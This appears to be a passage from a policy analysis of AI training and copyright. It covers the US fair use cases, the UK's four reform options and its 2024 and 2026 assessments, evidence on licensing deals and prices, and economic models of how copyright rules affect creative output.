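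The main economic claim in the Justice Department's brief, as quoted by Albanese (2026) in *U.S. Department of Justice Files Legal Brief*, is that "paid licensing" would put American AI companies at a competitive disadvantage. The size of that disadvantage depends on the cost of licences. Meta expected its generative AI products to bring in at least $460 billion over ten years, and the $100 million it considered spending on books is about 0.02% of that. Books are only one kind of training material, but the comparison suggests that licence fees would have to be far higher to affect a large developer's position. Judge Chhabria called it "ridiculous" to suggest that rulings against developers would stop the technology.

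Smaller developers have a stronger case. The investment firm Andreessen Horowitz told the Copyright Office that only the richest companies could afford licences, and that this would protect those companies from competition. ASCAP, which collects royalties for songwriters, replied that grants or public funding could help smaller firms.

Abu-Fadel (2026) reports in *Justice Department backs OpenAI in copyright fight with The New York Times* that the department also warned that a victory for the Times would put smaller publishers at a disadvantage. Big publishers would probably receive most of the licensing money because large catalogues are easier to license. But small publishers would earn no training fees under a fair use ruling either, so they would be worse off only if the large publishers used the income to compete with them or if chatbots favoured licensed sources.

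The department's warnings about prosperity and national security are harder to test. The Encompass opinion piece makes a similar argument for Europe. By its calculation, the creative industries would have to grow by more than 9% to offset a 1% fall in the output of technology, finance, cars, drugs and chemicals. That shows how much larger those sectors are, but not that licence fees would shrink them.

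The brief also asks the court to judge training separately from what a model produces, according to Lowenstein Sandler's *US Government Backs Fair Use for AI Training in OpenAI Copyright Litigation*. It calls Chhabria's reasoning on market harm "deeply flawed", according to IPWatchdog's *DOJ Sides with OpenAI, Warns Obstacles to AI Development Threaten National Security* (2026). Separating the two stages would largely remove dilution from consideration. Authors could not sue to recover sales lost to an AI novel that copies no one's text, because the novel would not infringe copyright, and those losses would no longer count against the training.

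The New York case may produce some of the evidence that *Kadrey* lacked. In January 2026 the court ordered OpenAI to give the plaintiffs 20 million anonymised ChatGPT logs, Law360 reported. The logs could show how often people ask for news and how closely the answers follow published articles, but not whether those people would otherwise have visited the newspaper's website. According to OpenAI's *Reporting the facts about the New York Times' lawsuit*, however, the plaintiffs withdrew a key study in the autumn of 2026 after OpenAI complained that their lawyers had not disclosed paying for it.

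The fair use question was still before the court on 30 October 2026, when the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, filed a brief warning against a narrower rule. McSherry and Noble (2026) explain the group's position in *Rewriting Copyright Law for Generative AI Would Hurt Everyone*.

Appeal courts may disagree with the California judges. In February 2025 a Delaware judge ruled against Ross Intelligence, which had used a competitor's summaries of legal cases to build its own research tool. The appeal was still pending in January 2026. One regional appeal court's decision does not bind courts in other regions, so training could be fair use in California and require a licence in New York until the Supreme Court or Congress settles the matter.

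## The United Kingdom's four options, 2024 to 2026

Most leading AI models are trained in the United States, so the unsettled American cases also affect what a British copyright exception could achieve. In December 2024 British officials rated an exception with rights reservation as positive for the country overall. In March 2026 they reassessed that exception and the same three alternatives, and recommended none of the four.

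The four options were the status quo, licensing in all cases, a broad exception, and an exception that lets rights holders opt out (rights reservation). Licensing in all cases would leave the rules on copying much the same but make developers disclose what they train on. Under the 2026 version of this option, a model trained abroad could be offered in Britain only if its training had complied with British copyright law. The exception with opt-out would also include disclosure rules.

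The previous government proposed a broad exception with few restrictions in 2022 but never introduced it. The IPO said a 2021 consultation had produced almost no figures on text and data mining. When officials returned to the subject in 2024, they still could not put a money value on any effect.

### The reasoning of December 2024

The IPO set three objectives. Right holders should be able to control the use of their works and charge for it, developers should have easy and lawful access to large amounts of material, and both sides should know the rules and what developers had used. The IPO expected the status quo to meet none of these objectives and so rejected it. It thought licensing in all cases would fail developers and a broad exception would fail right holders, which left the exception with opt-out.

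Its case for that option has four steps:

1. Developers and right holders disagree about what the law allows, which discourages investment in AI and leaves creators without full payment.
2. An exception with opt-outs and disclosure rules settles the dispute. Developers can use unreserved works for free, and right holders can enforce their reservations.
3. Developers invest more in Britain and buy more licences for reserved works.
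4. Better models and wider use of AI raise productivity, and the creative industries grow too.

The first step looked weaker after the consultation, in which many right holders said British law was already clear and their problem was enforcing it. Clarity would be worth more to small developers, who cannot afford a High Court case that costs each side £250,000 to £1 million.

The second step combines measures with different effects. British law already required a licence for most commercial training, so an exception can only remove that requirement for some works. Right holders would gain mainly from disclosure and easier enforcement, which the IPO also listed as possible parts of the option of requiring licences in all cases. The exception itself would raise their income only if it drew developers to Britain who then paid for reserved works. Officials made a similar mistake in 2012, when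 they credited a copyright exception with the whole benefit of text mining.

The IPO expected its preferred option to have a positive effect on businesses and an uncertain effect on households. It rated the total effect as positive because the direct effects on business were easier to attribute to the policy. But it classed every benefit as indirect, and the only direct effects it listed were costs, such as setting up opt-outs and disclosing training data. Giving more weight to direct effects should therefore have made the total less favourable. The IPO did not rate the other options this way, so readers could not compare ratings across the options.

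The IPO thought setting up opt-outs could cost millions of pounds in total. Britain has about 265,000 creative businesses. At an assumed £20 an hour, one hour's work by each would cost £5.3 million, and one 7.5-hour day would cost about £40 million. The IPO's figure is plausible if most businesses need only an hour or two, or never opt out. Businesses that do opt out may have to repeat some of the work whenever they publish something new.

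### The assumption that licence income would not fall

The IPO's reasoning depended on the assumption that right holders' licence income would not fall. Elsewhere in the same document, the IPO called the direction of the effect uncertain and listed lost revenue among the costs.

The Intellectual Property Office (IPO) gave examples of how licensing income could rise or fall. If all the main news publishers reserved the rights to their articles, developers who wanted accurate answers about current events would have to buy licences. A developer who wanted pictures of cats and dogs would have little reason to pay, because millions would be available without reserved rights. The IPO expected the effects to vary but licensing to increase overall.

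More deals would not necessarily mean more income. Suppose right holders earn £80 million a year from works that are hard to replace and £20 million from generic ones. If an exception halves the income from generic works, they lose £10 million, and the other works must earn 12.5% more to make up for it. If the split were reversed, the loss would be £40 million, and the hard-to-replace works would have to earn three times as much. The IPO had no figures for the split or for the changes in income.

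Even if total income held steady, photographers who sell generic pictures could lose while newspapers gained. The IPO nevertheless rated the effects on distribution as neutral, because it expected opt-outs to protect small businesses. It also thought few right holders would lose income, since those already selling licences were very likely to reserve their works. That is reasonable for existing deals, but it leaves out income that right holders might later have earned from works they never reserved.

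### What the consultation produced

The consultation ran from 17 December 2024 to 25 February 2025. While it was open, a member of the House of Lords complained that ministers had done "little or none" of the necessary assessment of the effect on creators, according to Parallel Parliament's *Creative Industries* (2025), a record of the debate.

The IPO had hoped that respondents would supply the figures it lacked. It received about 11,500 responses, most of them opposed to its preferred option. The government's progress statement of December 2025 reported only the preferences that people entered on the online portal, while the final report of March 2026 also counted preferences that officials identified in emails.

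| Preferred option | Online portal | Portal and email |
|---|---|---|
| Licensing in all cases | 88% | 81% |
| Status quo | 7% | 10% |
| Exception with opt-out | 3% | 3% |
| Broad exception | 0.5% | Not given |

More than 3,000 responses followed templates circulated by campaigning organisations and individuals. Even if all of them came through the portal and backed licensing in all cases, removing 3,000 would leave support for that option at about 83%. Who chose to reply had a bigger influence on the result. Most responses came from creators and the creative industries, while most technology respondents favoured one of the two exceptions. The percentages therefore measure the strength of organised opposition and don't show which option would produce the largest economic gain.

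The written answers were more useful, because they contained opposite forecasts of how many works right holders would reserve. Many right holders thought opting out would be so difficult that most works would remain free to copy, making the option similar to a broad exception. Several developers expected so many reservations that they would be unable to collect enough material and would be little better off than under the status quo. The European Union's similar rule could supply evidence, but nobody had measured how much right holders had reserved there.

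The consultation had also become part of a dispute in Parliament over the Data (Use and Access) Bill, to which Baroness Kidron proposed amendments requiring developers to disclose the copyright works they had used. According to the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee's *AI, copyright and the creative industries* (2026), more than 400 people and organisations in the creative industries signed a letter supporting the amendments, while AI founders and investors called the amendments a threat to Britain's AI prospects. The Act passed in 2025 instead required the government to publish a report and an economic assessment of all four options by 18 March 2026.

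### The four options under two forecasts

The UK government's 2026 assessment again put no money value on any option. The Regulatory Policy Committee had reviewed the December 2024 document, but the Act did not require it to review the new one.

The main change was to the counterfactual, for which officials used two forecasts of what would happen without a change in the law. In the **limited licensing** forecast, developers keep training in permissive countries and pay little for works that anyone can open online. In the **expanding licensing** forecast, foreign courts or governments restrict unlicensed training, or website owners get better at blocking crawlers, so developers buy more licences. Officials expected licensing of private archives and paywalled material to grow in either case.

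The table summarises the changes they described, compared with the status quo. They did not score the options themselves.

| Option and group | Limited licensing | Expanding licensing |
|---|---|---|
| **Licensing in all cases** | | |
| Right holders | Gain, unless developers leave Britain | Smaller gain |
| Developers | High compliance costs | Smaller extra cost |
| Users | Possible loss of models, higher prices | Smaller risk |
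| **Broad exception** | | |
| Right holders | Limited loss | Larger loss |
| Developers | Gain, mainly for British firms | Larger gain |
| Users | Little change | Possible gain from British tools |
| **Exception with opt-out** | | |
| Right holders | Opt-out costs, little change in fees | Fees could rise or fall |
| Developers | Small gain | Larger gain if few works are reserved |
| Users | Little change | Possible gain from British tools |

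**Licensing in all cases** would have the largest effect in the limited forecast, because developers would have to pay for training they now do abroad without licences. If other countries already required licences, the British rule would add little. Large developers could absorb the cost more easily than small ones, and some work on frontier models might leave Britain. Officials knew of no frontier models being trained in British data centres, so this work consists of activities such as system design. It contributed about £2 billion to GVA in 2024. Businesses and households might trust AI products more if they knew developers had paid for the training data, but they could also face higher prices. Most of these effects depend on applying British law to foreign models. Otherwise, the option would be close to the status quo with added disclosure.

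**A broad exception** would change little for large foreign developers in the limited forecast, since they already train elsewhere without paying. The main gain would go to smaller British firms that fine-tune existing models (adapt them with specialist data) and cannot easily move that work abroad. In the expanding forecast, the exception would let developers avoid licences that they needed in other countries. British right holders would lose more income than in the limited forecast because they would otherwise have earned more.

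Gains to developers and losses to right holders grow together, so knowing which forecast is more likely would not show whether Britain benefits. If the developers are foreign, the country loses the licence fees they would have paid and gains only the extra activity they bring. Onward, a think tank that supports an exception, argues that the present law drives developers abroad, including British ones. That would increase the possible gain from an exception, but only if copyright is the main reason they leave.

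**An exception with opt-out** could leave right holders worse off in the limited forecast even if their fees did not change, because they would have to learn the new system, mark their works and check whether developers complied. Reserving their rights in Britain would also do little to limit copying in the United States. Small British developers would have to track reservations, and officials described a worst case in which large competitors trained abroad. In the expanding forecast, the effect on fees would depend on how many works right holders reserved and whether developers respected the reservations.

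Officials forecast growth in licensing from legal and technical causes together, which obscured how much right holders' losses under a broad British exception would depend on the cause. If licensing grows because American courts require it, the exception would let developers avoid those rulings, and both foreign and British right holders would lose income. A British assessment would count only the British losses. If licensing grows because websites block crawlers more effectively, right holders would lose much less, because the exception would apply only to works that a developer can lawfully access. They could keep charging the developers they had blocked, provided that bypassing a block did not count as lawful access.

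Officials also gave no probabilities for the two forecasts, so readers cannot combine the columns into one expected result.

The government then dropped its preference for the exception with opt-out, set aside the broad exception "at this time", and decided not to extend British copyright law to models trained abroad. The status quo, which the IPO had rejected in 2024, therefore remains in force for now. Some respondents had suggested a narrower exception for scientific research or other public benefits. Officials thought it could help British researchers and small firms with less harm to licence income, but did not assess it because its scope was undecided.

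### The £20 billion to £90 billion projection

The assessment's large money figures are forecasts for AI as a whole. One is that the British AI sector could produce between £20 billion and £90 billion of GVA in 2030. Officials started with the sector's 2024 output and applied a constant yearly growth rate, g, for six years:

GVA in 2030 = £11.8 billion × (1 + g)⁶

They used 10% and 40% as the low and high rates, based loosely on the growth of earlier technologies. The table adds two other rates they mentioned.

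| Yearly growth | Source of the rate | GVA in 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| 8% | Railways | £18.7 billion |
| 10% | Officials' low estimate | £20.9 billion |
| 40% | Mobile phones, officials' high estimate | £88.8 billion |
| 79% | British AI sector, 2022 to 2024 | £388 billion |

At a growth rate of 79%, the AI sector would reach about 16% of the size of today's whole economy by 2030. Officials had good reason not to assume that rate, but the range shows how much the result depends on the rate chosen. The projected figures include the £11.8 billion the sector already produced, so the increase is about £9 billion to £77 billion.

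Officials described the projected increase as growth without government intervention, so it belongs to the status quo and none of it is a benefit of changing copyright law. To estimate an exception's effect, they would need to subtract this projection from a second one for the AI sector with the exception in place.

If an exception raised yearly growth from 10% to 11%, it would add about £1.2 billion to the sector's GVA in 2030. A rise from 40% to 41% would add about £3.9 billion. Officials had no evidence for a one-point increase or any other figure. They reported that the sector's output more than doubled between 2023 and 2024 under existing law, so copyright had not stopped the sector as a whole from growing, though growth might have been faster with an exception.

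Defenders of copyright also cite industry totals, which do not show the effect of a change in the law either. The Lords committee called the creative industries an economic powerhouse, citing their GVA of £124 billion in 2023 and a forecast of £141 billion by 2030. The 2026 assessment put GVA for 2024 at £146 billion, above the 2030 forecast, although differences in prices and later revisions may explain part of the gap.

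Long-term projections for the creative industries are also unstable. Officials projected that the industries' annual GVA would be £60 billion higher by 2035, after adjusting for inflation. The same method had given £40 billion before they updated the figures from 2023 to 2024. Neither projection accounts for AI's effect on creative work.

### The gain from using AI

The other large figure covers businesses and people who use AI. The OECD estimated that AI could add 0.4 to 1.3 percentage points to Britain's productivity growth. Officials converted this to £55 billion to £140 billion of extra GVA in 2030 and described the estimates as highly uncertain. They did not show the conversion, but it must involve more than simple multiplication, because the high productivity figure is 3.25 times the low one while the high GVA figure is only about 2.5 times the low one.

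Like Australia's, this estimate covers AI as a whole, and British firms can already use models trained abroad. Among British firms that use AI, about 44% use ready-made external software and 22% use AI developed in-house. An exception would matter more to firms that develop their own AI, because they are more likely to copy works themselves.

A survey by the Office for National Statistics suggests that copyright keeps few firms from adopting AI. About 3% of businesses named regulation as a barrier, and 37% of those, or 1.1% of all businesses, mentioned copyright risk.

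If these firms are typical in size, would gain nothing from AI under the present law, and would receive their full share of the benefit under an exception, they would account for about £0.6 billion to £1.6 billion of the £55 billion to £140 billion. This estimate may be too high because some of the firms probably use AI already and an exception would not remove every legal risk. It could also be too low because the survey counts a large company and a corner shop equally, and large firms use AI more often.

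Other surveys found more concern, but their questions were broader. In research for the government's technology department, 28% of businesses said that regulation, including data protection rules, prevented them from adopting AI. Public First, a research firm working for Microsoft, found that 19% of firms already mine text or data, and that 39% of those saw legal risk as a barrier to using more AI. That is about 7% of all firms, but the answers cover any legal risk, and only the 1% figure is specifically about copyright.

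Officials argued that even a modest rise in AI adoption could bring large gains. This is arithmetically true because the total is so large, but it does not show that a copyright exception would cause the rise. The share of firms using AI increased from 16% to 25% during 2025, while the law stayed the same.

### Would developers withdraw their models?

The adoption figures are more relevant to the option of requiring licences in all cases, because it could cut off models that people in Britain already use. If foreign developers had to follow British copyright rules, some might leave the market instead of paying. Right holders would then receive no extra fees from those developers, and British firms that build products on their models would lose an essential input.

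Officials' main example was Meta, which cancelled the European Union release of one of its Llama models in 2024 and blamed unpredictable regulation. They also cited research by ACT, a trade association for small technology firms, in which six in ten EU and British start-ups and small firms reported delayed access to frontier models. In a survey for CCIA, a technology trade association, 83% of 500 people in Britain's AI industry expected disclosure rules to delay new services. The Centre for British Progress, a think tank, predicted that full licensing would seriously harm AI adoption.

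This is fairly weak evidence about copyright. Meta complained about regulation in general, and ACT's figure does not separate copyright from other rules. CCIA's members mostly want an exception, and its survey asked what people expected developers to do. Another think tank, the Social Market Foundation, thought adoption was "likely to continue apace" whatever Britain did about copyright. Officials noted that developers had not withdrawn from the European Union in response to its disclosure rules.

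But the European Union asks developers to respect opt-outs and summarise their training data, not to license every protected work. Its experience is reassuring about the disclosure rules in the exception with opt-out, but is much weaker evidence about a universal licensing requirement.

A developer's choice can be written as a simple comparison. It would leave if:

C × (1 − a) > P

Suppose a developer makes £200 million a year from British customers before the cost of meeting the British rules, which is £500 million a year. If no other country requires licences, the British rules add the full £500 million, and the developer leaves the British market. If similar rules elsewhere mean it would pay 70% of that cost anyway, the British rules add only £150 million, and it stays. This is why officials expected requiring licences in all cases to be less disruptive in the expanding forecast.

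C could be very high because British law also protects most foreign works, so a developer might need licences from owners around the world to serve one medium-sized market. Right holders would have a reason to keep fees low enough for developers to stay, but thousands of them would each set a price without considering the total. A single collective licence would deal with that problem, though no application under Britain's existing scheme for such licences had succeeded by 2020. Instead of paying in full or leaving, developers could also delay a release, remove features, or offer Britain a model trained on a smaller, licensed dataset.

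Withdrawal may be unlikely, but the possible loss is large. If withdrawal removed a tenth of the expected gain from AI adoption, a share invented here for illustration, Britain would lose £5.5 billion to £14 billion in 2030. At an equally illustrative probability of 5%, the expected loss would be £275 million to £700 million a year. Officials put worldwide sales of AI training datasets at £2.2 billion, and only part of any increase would go to British right holders. Supporters of strict licensing would have to rule out a risk of this size.

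The Lords committee was more worried about weakening copyright for too little gain. It found only limited evidence that doing so would significantly expand the AI sector, and called the exchange "a poor bet". It recommended ruling out an exception with opt-out and making disclosure compulsory without overburdening small British AI firms. The committee was right that officials had not measured any gain to set against the harm to right holders. It called that harm "predictable", which may be right about its direction, but officials had no figure for its size either.

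The courts could also change the rules on foreign models. In 2025 the High Court ruled in the picture agency Getty Images' case against the developer Stability AI that a model trained abroad does not infringe British copyright when it contains no copies of the works. Getty took the case to the Court of Appeal in 2026, according to *Why Getty's appeal won't address all UK AI copyright questions*, by the law firm Pinsent Masons. A broad ruling for Getty could require licences for some imported models without new legislation, and officials would then have to revise the baseline for every option.

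### After the March 2026 assessment

On 21 April 2026 a member of the House of Lords asked whether an assessment with no preferred option fully met the government's obligations under section 135 of the Act. Baroness Lloyd of Effra replied for the government a week later that the law required an assessment of each of the four options and that officials had provided one (Parallel Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). Her answer fits the government's summary of the Act, which describes an assessment of the effects on owners and developers, including individuals and small businesses, and mentions no recommendation. But officials said that any future bill would need a new and fuller assessment.

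No bill has followed. On 15 May the government told the Lords Communications and Digital Committee that it had no current plans to amend copyright law, according to the law firm Berry Smith's *Report on AI, Copyright, and the Creative Industries*. In *Committee publishes Government response to AI and copyright report* (2026), the committee's chair, Baroness Keeley, welcomed the end of the government's preference for an opt-out, which she said would have been unworkable.

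In the March assessment, officials said they had commissioned research on the supply of and demand for creative works for AI training, partly to help build a framework for quantifying the effects of copyright reform. They also planned to ask AI firms how copyright affects their work, especially fine-tuning, and to survey its effect on businesses that use AI. By early December 2026, the government did not appear to have published any results from the commissioned research.

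Other promised work was also unfinished. In August the government answered Phelan's petition *Protect creators' rights*, which called for compulsory disclosure of training data. It said it would consider best practice on disclosure in a review, announced in March, of how creators control their works. On 13 October Dame Caroline Dinenage, who chairs the Commons committee responsible for culture and digital policy, wrote to the minister for creative industries to ask when that review would appear. In the letter, published as the House of Commons' *AI and copyright* (2026), she also asked which minister was now responsible for AI and copyright after government departments were reorganised.

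## Evidence on licensing income and creative output

To estimate what an exception would cost creators, officials need to know how much creators would earn from AI licences under current law, and how much less they would produce without that income. Deals signed since 2023 give a rough idea of the earnings. There is less evidence on output, and much of it concerns competition from AI, which an exception may hardly change.

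### How many licences developers buy

Published counts of AI licensing deals differ widely because they measure different things. British officials' figure of about 14 major deals in 2024 comes from CREATe's analysis of press reports. It includes a deal with the Financial Times, which is based in Britain but owned by the Japanese company Nikkei, so some of that income may go abroad. *We need clarity about the deals between AI companies and news publishers* (Simon, 2024) cites a count of at least 26 deals with news publishers worldwide by October 2024. Ed Newton-Rex, who campaigns for licensed training, told a UK Parliament committee that there were at least 30 very large deals before 2025, and more that the press had not reported.

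Later counts are higher. The newsletter Media and the Machine listed 91 deals in *AI Content Licensing Deals* (2026). The consultancy WPI Economics counted 274 across the creative sectors, according to Music Week's *BPI report*. Interspace Music's *BPI Report Counts 274 AI Licensing Deals Across Creative Industries* notes that some of these cover tools for identifying content and managing rights, not training. The running list in Copyright Alliance's *AI Licensing for Creative Works* includes agreements between one small company, ProRata.ai, and more than 500 news publications and other right holders. ProRata shares revenue with publishers, so a newspaper can sign a deal and earn very little.

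The licensing market is growing, but the cause is uncertain. Media and the Machine's *AI Content Deals Hit New High* counted 10 deals before July 2025 and 22 afterwards. (The 10 is an undercount if Newton-Rex is right about 2024.) That July, Cloudflare, whose network serves about a fifth of websites, launched tools for blocking AI crawlers, and the newsletter lists blocking as one of four reasons for the increase. But the ruling on Anthropic's pirated books came only weeks before the launch, and the company's settlement followed in August, so developers also had a new legal reason to buy licences. As with the British forecasts, the cost of a broad exception depends on whether blocking or legal risk is driving the growth.

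Large right holders have signed most of the deals. In music, the three major record companies, the independent labels' agency Merlin and collecting societies negotiated most of the 26 main agreements, according to Interspace Music's *BPI Report Outlines AI Licensing Recommendations*. BPI, the record labels' trade association, commissioned the WPI research. BPI's *UK music industry on the cusp of AI licensing boom* (2026) says 77% of surveyed labels see AI licensing as key to future growth but only 16% are exploring it. BPI takes the gap as a sign of how much the market could grow, but it could equally mean that small labels have looked for buyers and not found any.

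Book and journal publishing has the longest record of licensing. Publishers have licensed text mining for a decade and AI training since 2023, according to CEPIC's *Content Superpower* (2026), which summarises an industry report. Library Learning Space reports that the same study predicts every major British academic publisher will be in the market by the end of 2026. This is good evidence that a licensing market can exist, but it is little help in judging the effect on creative output, because academic authors do not depend on the fees.

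### What developers pay, and who receives it

The biggest news publishers sell access to their material for a yearly fee. According to Quartz (2026), News Corp's deal averages about $50 million a year, Amazon pays the New York Times $20 million to $25 million, and OpenAI pays the Financial Times $5 million to $10 million. Oderinwale and Kazlauskas collected prices for other kinds of material.

| Material | Buyer | Reported price | Do the original creators get a share? |
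|---|---|---|---|
| News Corp articles | OpenAI | Over $250 million for five years | No |
| Reddit posts | Google | About $60 million a year | No |
| HarperCollins non-fiction | Microsoft | $5,000 a book | Yes, half |
| Independent music | European AI music firms | €0.30 to €2 a track | Yes |
| Unpublished video | OpenAI, Meta | $1 to $4 a minute | Yes |
| Freepik pictures | Unnamed AI firms | 2 to 4 cents a picture | No |

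News Corp receives part of its payment as credits for OpenAI's services, which are worth less than the same amount in cash to a company that would not otherwise have bought them.

The HarperCollins deal is the best documented for individual authors. Hundreds have agreed to it, and each receives $2,500. The deal lasts three years and authors must opt in, according to Open Data Labs' *Major AI Training Data Deals (2020–2025)*. The payment comes to about $830 a year for a book already written, so it encourages an author to write the next one only if the author expects another such offer or uses the money to buy writing time. The price also could not apply to everything developers use. At $5,000 each, a million books would cost $5 billion, well above the £2.2 billion that British officials give for worldwide sales of AI training datasets.

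In most deals the creators' share is either zero or unknown. CREATe's *Copyright and AI* (2025) found that licensing income does not translate transparently into royalties for authors and performers, whose earnings had fallen dramatically over the previous decade. Leidig and Hyde, in *AI firms are paying millions for journalism*, make the same complaint about reporters. Le Monde is an exception, giving its journalists 25% of its AI revenue after pressure from their union. CREATe wants creators to have a legal right to share in what publishers negotiate. This would move money from publishers to authors without changing the national total, but it could change how much authors write.

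The market for licensing content to AI developers is still small. Media and the Machine's *5 Takeaways from the AI Content Licensing Deals I'm Tracking* estimates it at $816 million a year (about £600 million). Four deals (Reddit with Google, News Corp and the magazine group Dotdash Meredith with OpenAI, and the New York Times with Amazon) account for nearly a fifth of that. The officials' £2.2 billion figure covers training datasets of every kind and equals about 1% of the £197 billion invested in AI in 2024, so developers could double their spending on data and add only about 1% to the total. If licence prices are low, free alternatives are a more likely reason than developers' budgets.

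### How free works affect the price of licensed ones

A developer will not pay more for an archive than it adds to what the developer can already get for nothing:

Highest price = V × (1 − s)

A developer will pay at most V(1 − s) for an archive, where V is what the archive would be worth to a developer with nothing similar and s is the share of that value that free works already provide. If a picture agency's archive has a V of $10 million and free pictures from the web provide half of that value, the developer will pay up to $5 million. If an exception adds enough free pictures to raise s to 90%, the ceiling falls to $1 million, even though the agency's own archive is still behind a paywall. An archive of court reports that exists nowhere else has an s near zero, so its price barely changes.

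Known prices are consistent with the idea that free alternatives lower what developers pay for training data. Freepik sold about 200 million pictures at a few cents each while developers could download LAION's billions of captioned web images for free, and Oderinwale and Kazlauskas conclude that public datasets hold down commercial prices. By contrast, Google and OpenAI paid for Reddit's posts, which had no equivalent elsewhere, after the company stopped letting crawlers collect them without permission.

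In the UK government's 2026 assessment, officials noted that if an exception made more open material available, developers might pay less for private archives, which the exception would not cover. Similarly, under an opt-out, a photographer who reserves every picture can still earn less because other photographers did not reserve theirs. Developers are also making more use of their own data and of synthetic data, meaning text or images generated by AI, which would lower the price of licensed material whatever happened to copyright law.

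An exception could instead increase licensing income for specialist material. Developers train first on huge public collections and then on small, carefully chosen ones, for which they pay premium prices. If the two are complements, cheaper bulk data could give developers more reason to buy specialist data. Developers also commission new work, and an exception would not affect that income because nobody can copy a work that does not exist yet. Mercor, which hires experts to write training material, had revenue running at about $450 million a year in 2025, more than half of the newsletter's estimate for all content licensing.

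Liang and Lu (2026), in *Creative Ownership in the Age of AI*, offer a theoretical reason why some works stay irreplaceable. They ask whether an AI could still have generated a given output if one particular work had been missing from its training data. If extremely unusual works are very rare, this becomes true of almost every output as the collection grows, because the same result can be reached in many ways. If highly unusual works keep appearing, some outputs still depend on a single work. By this reasoning, the owner of another stock photograph of a sunset loses all bargaining power in a large enough collection, while a highly original artist may keep some.

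For the rest of the open web, licences may never be practical. Sag (2025) argues in *The False Hope of Content Licensing at Internet Scale* that deals are feasible only with large, concentrated right holders and cannot supply the volume of data that leading models need. According to Liang and Lu, the economist Joshua Gans draws a similar distinction. He concludes that copyright strengthens incentives and leaves society better off when small models are trained on identifiable works, but that its effect is ambiguous when models are trained on the whole web, where advance licensing is not feasible. For those models, he suggests allowing the training but letting harmed right holders claim compensation afterwards. ProMarket's *Content Licensing Agreements Will Concentrate Markets Without Standardized Access* (2025) warns that private deals will also concentrate the AI market.

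Most sites would earn nothing from licensing under any rule, and a few hundred owners would earn a lot, so an assessment should not multiply the News Corp price by the number of websites. The exception's cost depends mainly on how many of those few hundred owners have material that developers can replace.

### What economic models predict about output

Economists Yang and Zhang modelled how copyright rules change the supply of new works over time. In their model, creators decide whether to make new works, AI firms decide how much to invest in better AI models, and each group's decision affects the other's. British officials, as well as Liang and Lu, summarise the findings.

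If developers already have plenty of data, letting them train on copyrighted works for free improves their models immediately and barely reduces the incentive to create. One more new work adds almost nothing to a huge collection, so a developer would have paid its creator little for it anyway.

If data are scarce, each new work matters to the model, so its creator could have charged a substantial fee. Free training removes that fee, which benefits AI firms in the short run. But creators then make fewer works, and the firms lose later because the next generation of models has less to learn from.

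Halving the number of new works matters less when developers already hold many works. If they hold 1,000 and creators would add 10, halving the new works leaves 1,005 instead of 1,010, or 0.5% fewer. If they hold only 10, it leaves 15 instead of 20, or 25% fewer. Oderinwale and Kazlauskas report that model performance typically rises with the amount of data raised to a power between 0.3 and 0.5. On that basis, performance would fall by about 0.2% in the first case and by 8% to 13% in the second.

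General web text is closer to the abundant case, while news is closer to the scarce one because even a large archive doesn't cover future events. A single exception could therefore be harmless for one kind of work and damaging for another. The model is also limited as a guide to policy because it mostly considers the supply of works as training data. It may overlook the loss to readers when a novel goes unwritten, even if no AI developer would have noticed its absence.

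British officials cited research by Goldberg and Lam (2025) to warn that overly permissive copyright may weaken incentives and eventually reduce the human work on which future models depend. They did not say how large this effect might be, and in the same assessment they described the overall effect on the creative industries as uncertain.

Luo, Manzoor and colleagues (2026) show in *Paying Creators for Training Data Can Increase AI Displacement* that paying creators can lead AI to displace more human work, whereas both of the results above suggest that payment protects it. In their model, a platform similar to Shutterstock sells pictures by two artists, one better than the other, along with AI pictures based on their work. An artist who leaves the platform takes her training data with her.

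In a hypothetical example, an illustrator spends £5,000 a year maintaining her catalogue and keeps half of her sales revenue. If the platform does not pay for training, she needs sales of £10,000 to stay. The platform wants her data for its AI, so it keeps the price of human-made pictures low enough for her to reach that figure. If the platform must instead share half of its £30,000 AI revenue equally between her and one other artist, she receives £7,500, which covers her costs even if she sells nothing. The platform can then raise the price of human-made pictures, so that her customers switch to AI, and still keep her data.

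The only change is that the platform no longer needs to protect an artist's sales; the AI's quality and cost stay the same. Both artists end up with more money and the economy's total gain rises, but buyers are worse off. As AI improves, the payments let the platform shift more sales to it until AI serves the whole market. Luo and colleagues find that the result holds when it is moderately difficult to get the AI to produce what a buyer wants, but demand for the artists returns if prompting takes enough effort.

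Without payment, the artist in the model is protected by her power to leave and withdraw her data. An exception would weaken that power, since developers could copy her work wherever they had lawful access to it, so the model is not an argument for an exception. The model shows that officials need to estimate fees, sales and output separately, because a licensing rule could raise artists' income while fewer people buy their pictures.

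Dai, Farboodi and colleagues (2026), in *Market Design for AI*, are also sceptical that strict copyright would restore creative incentives. In their model, a dominant AI firm can push the price it pays many separate creators below the level that would produce the best amount of work, even if negotiating costs nothing. The most original creators lose most because the firm prefers representative data, an effect the researchers call the "originality penalty".

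This result seems to contradict the British officials, who expect owners of hard-to-replace works to have the strongest bargaining position. Both can be right, because an unusual work may earn more than an ordinary one and still fall further short of its value to society. Dai and colleagues propose an intermediary that bargains for all creators together and pays more to those who contribute more. They assume that it knows everyone's contribution, which no collecting society does. Their result still matters for the option of licensing in all cases, because it suggests that the gain in output could be smaller than the fees imply.

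### Measured reactions to AI

The clearest measured decline is on Stack Overflow, a site where programmers answer each other's questions for free. Its traffic fell significantly after ChatGPT appeared, according to three studies that Dai and colleagues cite. Users turned to AI for answers and contributed fewer of their own. Contributors had never received licence fees, so such fees could not have prevented the decline. Dai and colleagues also cite a 2026 field experiment in which Google's AI summaries diverted readers from the publishers whose pages they summarised. Buying a licence for training would not stop that loss unless the licence also covered summaries.

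Peukert and colleagues, whose work Luo and colleagues cite, studied contributors to Unsplash, a site for free pictures that released 25,000 images for AI research in 2020. Photographers whose pictures were in the release left the site at a higher rate than usual and uploaded new work more slowly. They lost no fees, because their pictures were already free, so some creators evidently react to the use itself. A forecast based only on money would miss this reaction. However, the drop in uploads may overstate the loss of creative output, because photographers who leave one site can still publish elsewhere.

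Liang and Lu note that a surge of AI-generated titles led Amazon to limit how many books a person can self-publish on its Kindle store each week. Creative output measured by the number of new titles would therefore rise even if human authors were writing less. To monitor output, officials would have to count human and AI works separately, and there is no reliable way to do so when authors use AI for part of the work.

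### Forecasts of lost music and film revenue

The best-known industry forecast comes from CISAC, the international confederation of authors' societies, which published a study by the consultancy PMP Strategy in December 2024. PMP Strategy estimated that AI would put 24% of music creators' revenue and 21% of audiovisual creators' revenue at risk by 2028, with a combined loss of €22 billion over five years. CISAC's members collect royalties and would gain from a licensing requirement.

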